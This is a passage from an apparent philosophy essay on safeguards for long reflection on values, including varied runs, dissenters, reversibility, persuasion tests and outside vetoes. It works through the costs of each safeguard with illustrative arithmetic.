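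Yet Dai's example also supports getting away from society, since people could not have competed in devotion without an audience. Kruglanski and colleagues found that frustrated people moved towards whatever their circle valued, which suggests that an audience can shape opinions in either direction. Neither Carlsmith nor Dai has evidence about how a person's values would change over centuries alone. A cautious designer would run the process both in isolation and in company.

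### Safeguards and what they cost

**Varied runs** from different starting points can reveal when a result depends on accidents. Suppose half the starting points would turn Daniel into a fanatic. If designers chose ten at random, the chance that all ten runs would agree is about 0.2 percent (2 × 0.5¹⁰), so they would almost certainly notice that the starting point matters. But if Daniel distrusts newspapers at every starting point, ten runs might agree only because of that distrust. Carlsmith also raises the possibility of an idea so compelling that it takes over every version of a person, whatever precautions they take. When the runs disagree, somebody has to decide which ones count, using values that no procedure has improved yet.

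Contact with dissenters addresses the blind spots that copies of a person share. Derek Black changed partly because Allison Gornik kept supplying contrary studies over many months, and a copy of Black might not have thought to look for them. The person would need some reason to trust the dissenters, or he will dismiss them as members of an echo chamber dismiss the press. But the dissenters could include gifted fanatics. Every channel to the outside is also a channel for manipulation, which is why Christiano's readers wanted to close them.

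**Reversible steps** limit the damage from a mistake. Dai thinks the most important thing for now is to preserve "normative option value", the ability to do the best thing later, once people know what it is. Forethought also wants to keep many futures possible. Clara's story shows that being able to undo each step is not enough, because by the later stages she no longer wanted to go back. Someone who has not changed must therefore hold the power to reverse the change, such as a copy of the person from the first day. That copy may be unable to understand what the later self has learned. People and animals also go on suffering while society keeps its options open. Forethought's wish for structures that nobody can easily overturn conflicts with reversibility, because those structures might themselves be the mistake.

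**Tests for content-independent persuasion** are meant to detect arguments that would have worked for any conclusion. Designers could have equally skilled persuaders give one copy of Daniel the best case for a new value and another copy the best case for its opposite. If both copies changed their minds, neither change would deserve much weight. The 2026 chatbot experiments did something similar with conspiracy theories. Besides the limits Carlsmith pointed out, the test may require designers to create a fanatic on purpose. If simulated people can suffer or otherwise matter morally, running a thousand such tests might be a serious wrong.

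Outside vetoes are the strongest protection because they do not depend on the reflecting person's judgement. A panel of people who have stayed in ordinary life could reject any conclusion that horrified them. Such a panel would have stopped Clara at the locked door. But moral improvements have often horrified people too. A panel of typical Americans in 1800, for example, would have vetoed interracial marriage.

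Suppose reflection produces 100 changes in values, of which 80 are improvements and 20 are corruptions. A panel vetoes 90 percent of the corruptions, but it also vetoes 60 percent of the improvements because they look just as strange. It therefore blocks 18 corruptions and 48 improvements. If every change matters equally, the panel does more harm than good. It is worth having only if the average corruption does more than about 2.7 times (48 ÷ 18) as much harm as the average improvement does good.

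More vetoes make this worse. If twenty groups each have a veto, and each independently rejects a given improvement 10 percent of the time, only about 12 percent of improvements will pass (0.9²⁰).

The panel would block fewer improvements if it left people free to reach any conclusion and vetoed only actions that kill, imprison or permanently disempower others. A corruption of that kind could easily do more than 2.7 times as much harm as a typical improvement does good, so the calculation favours a veto in those cases. This narrower veto would have left Americans in 1800 free to argue for interracial marriage and to marry across racial lines. But some improvements take power away from people who want to keep it. If slaveholders had sat on the panel, they would have called abolition a permanent loss of their rights, and the people they enslaved would have had no seat.
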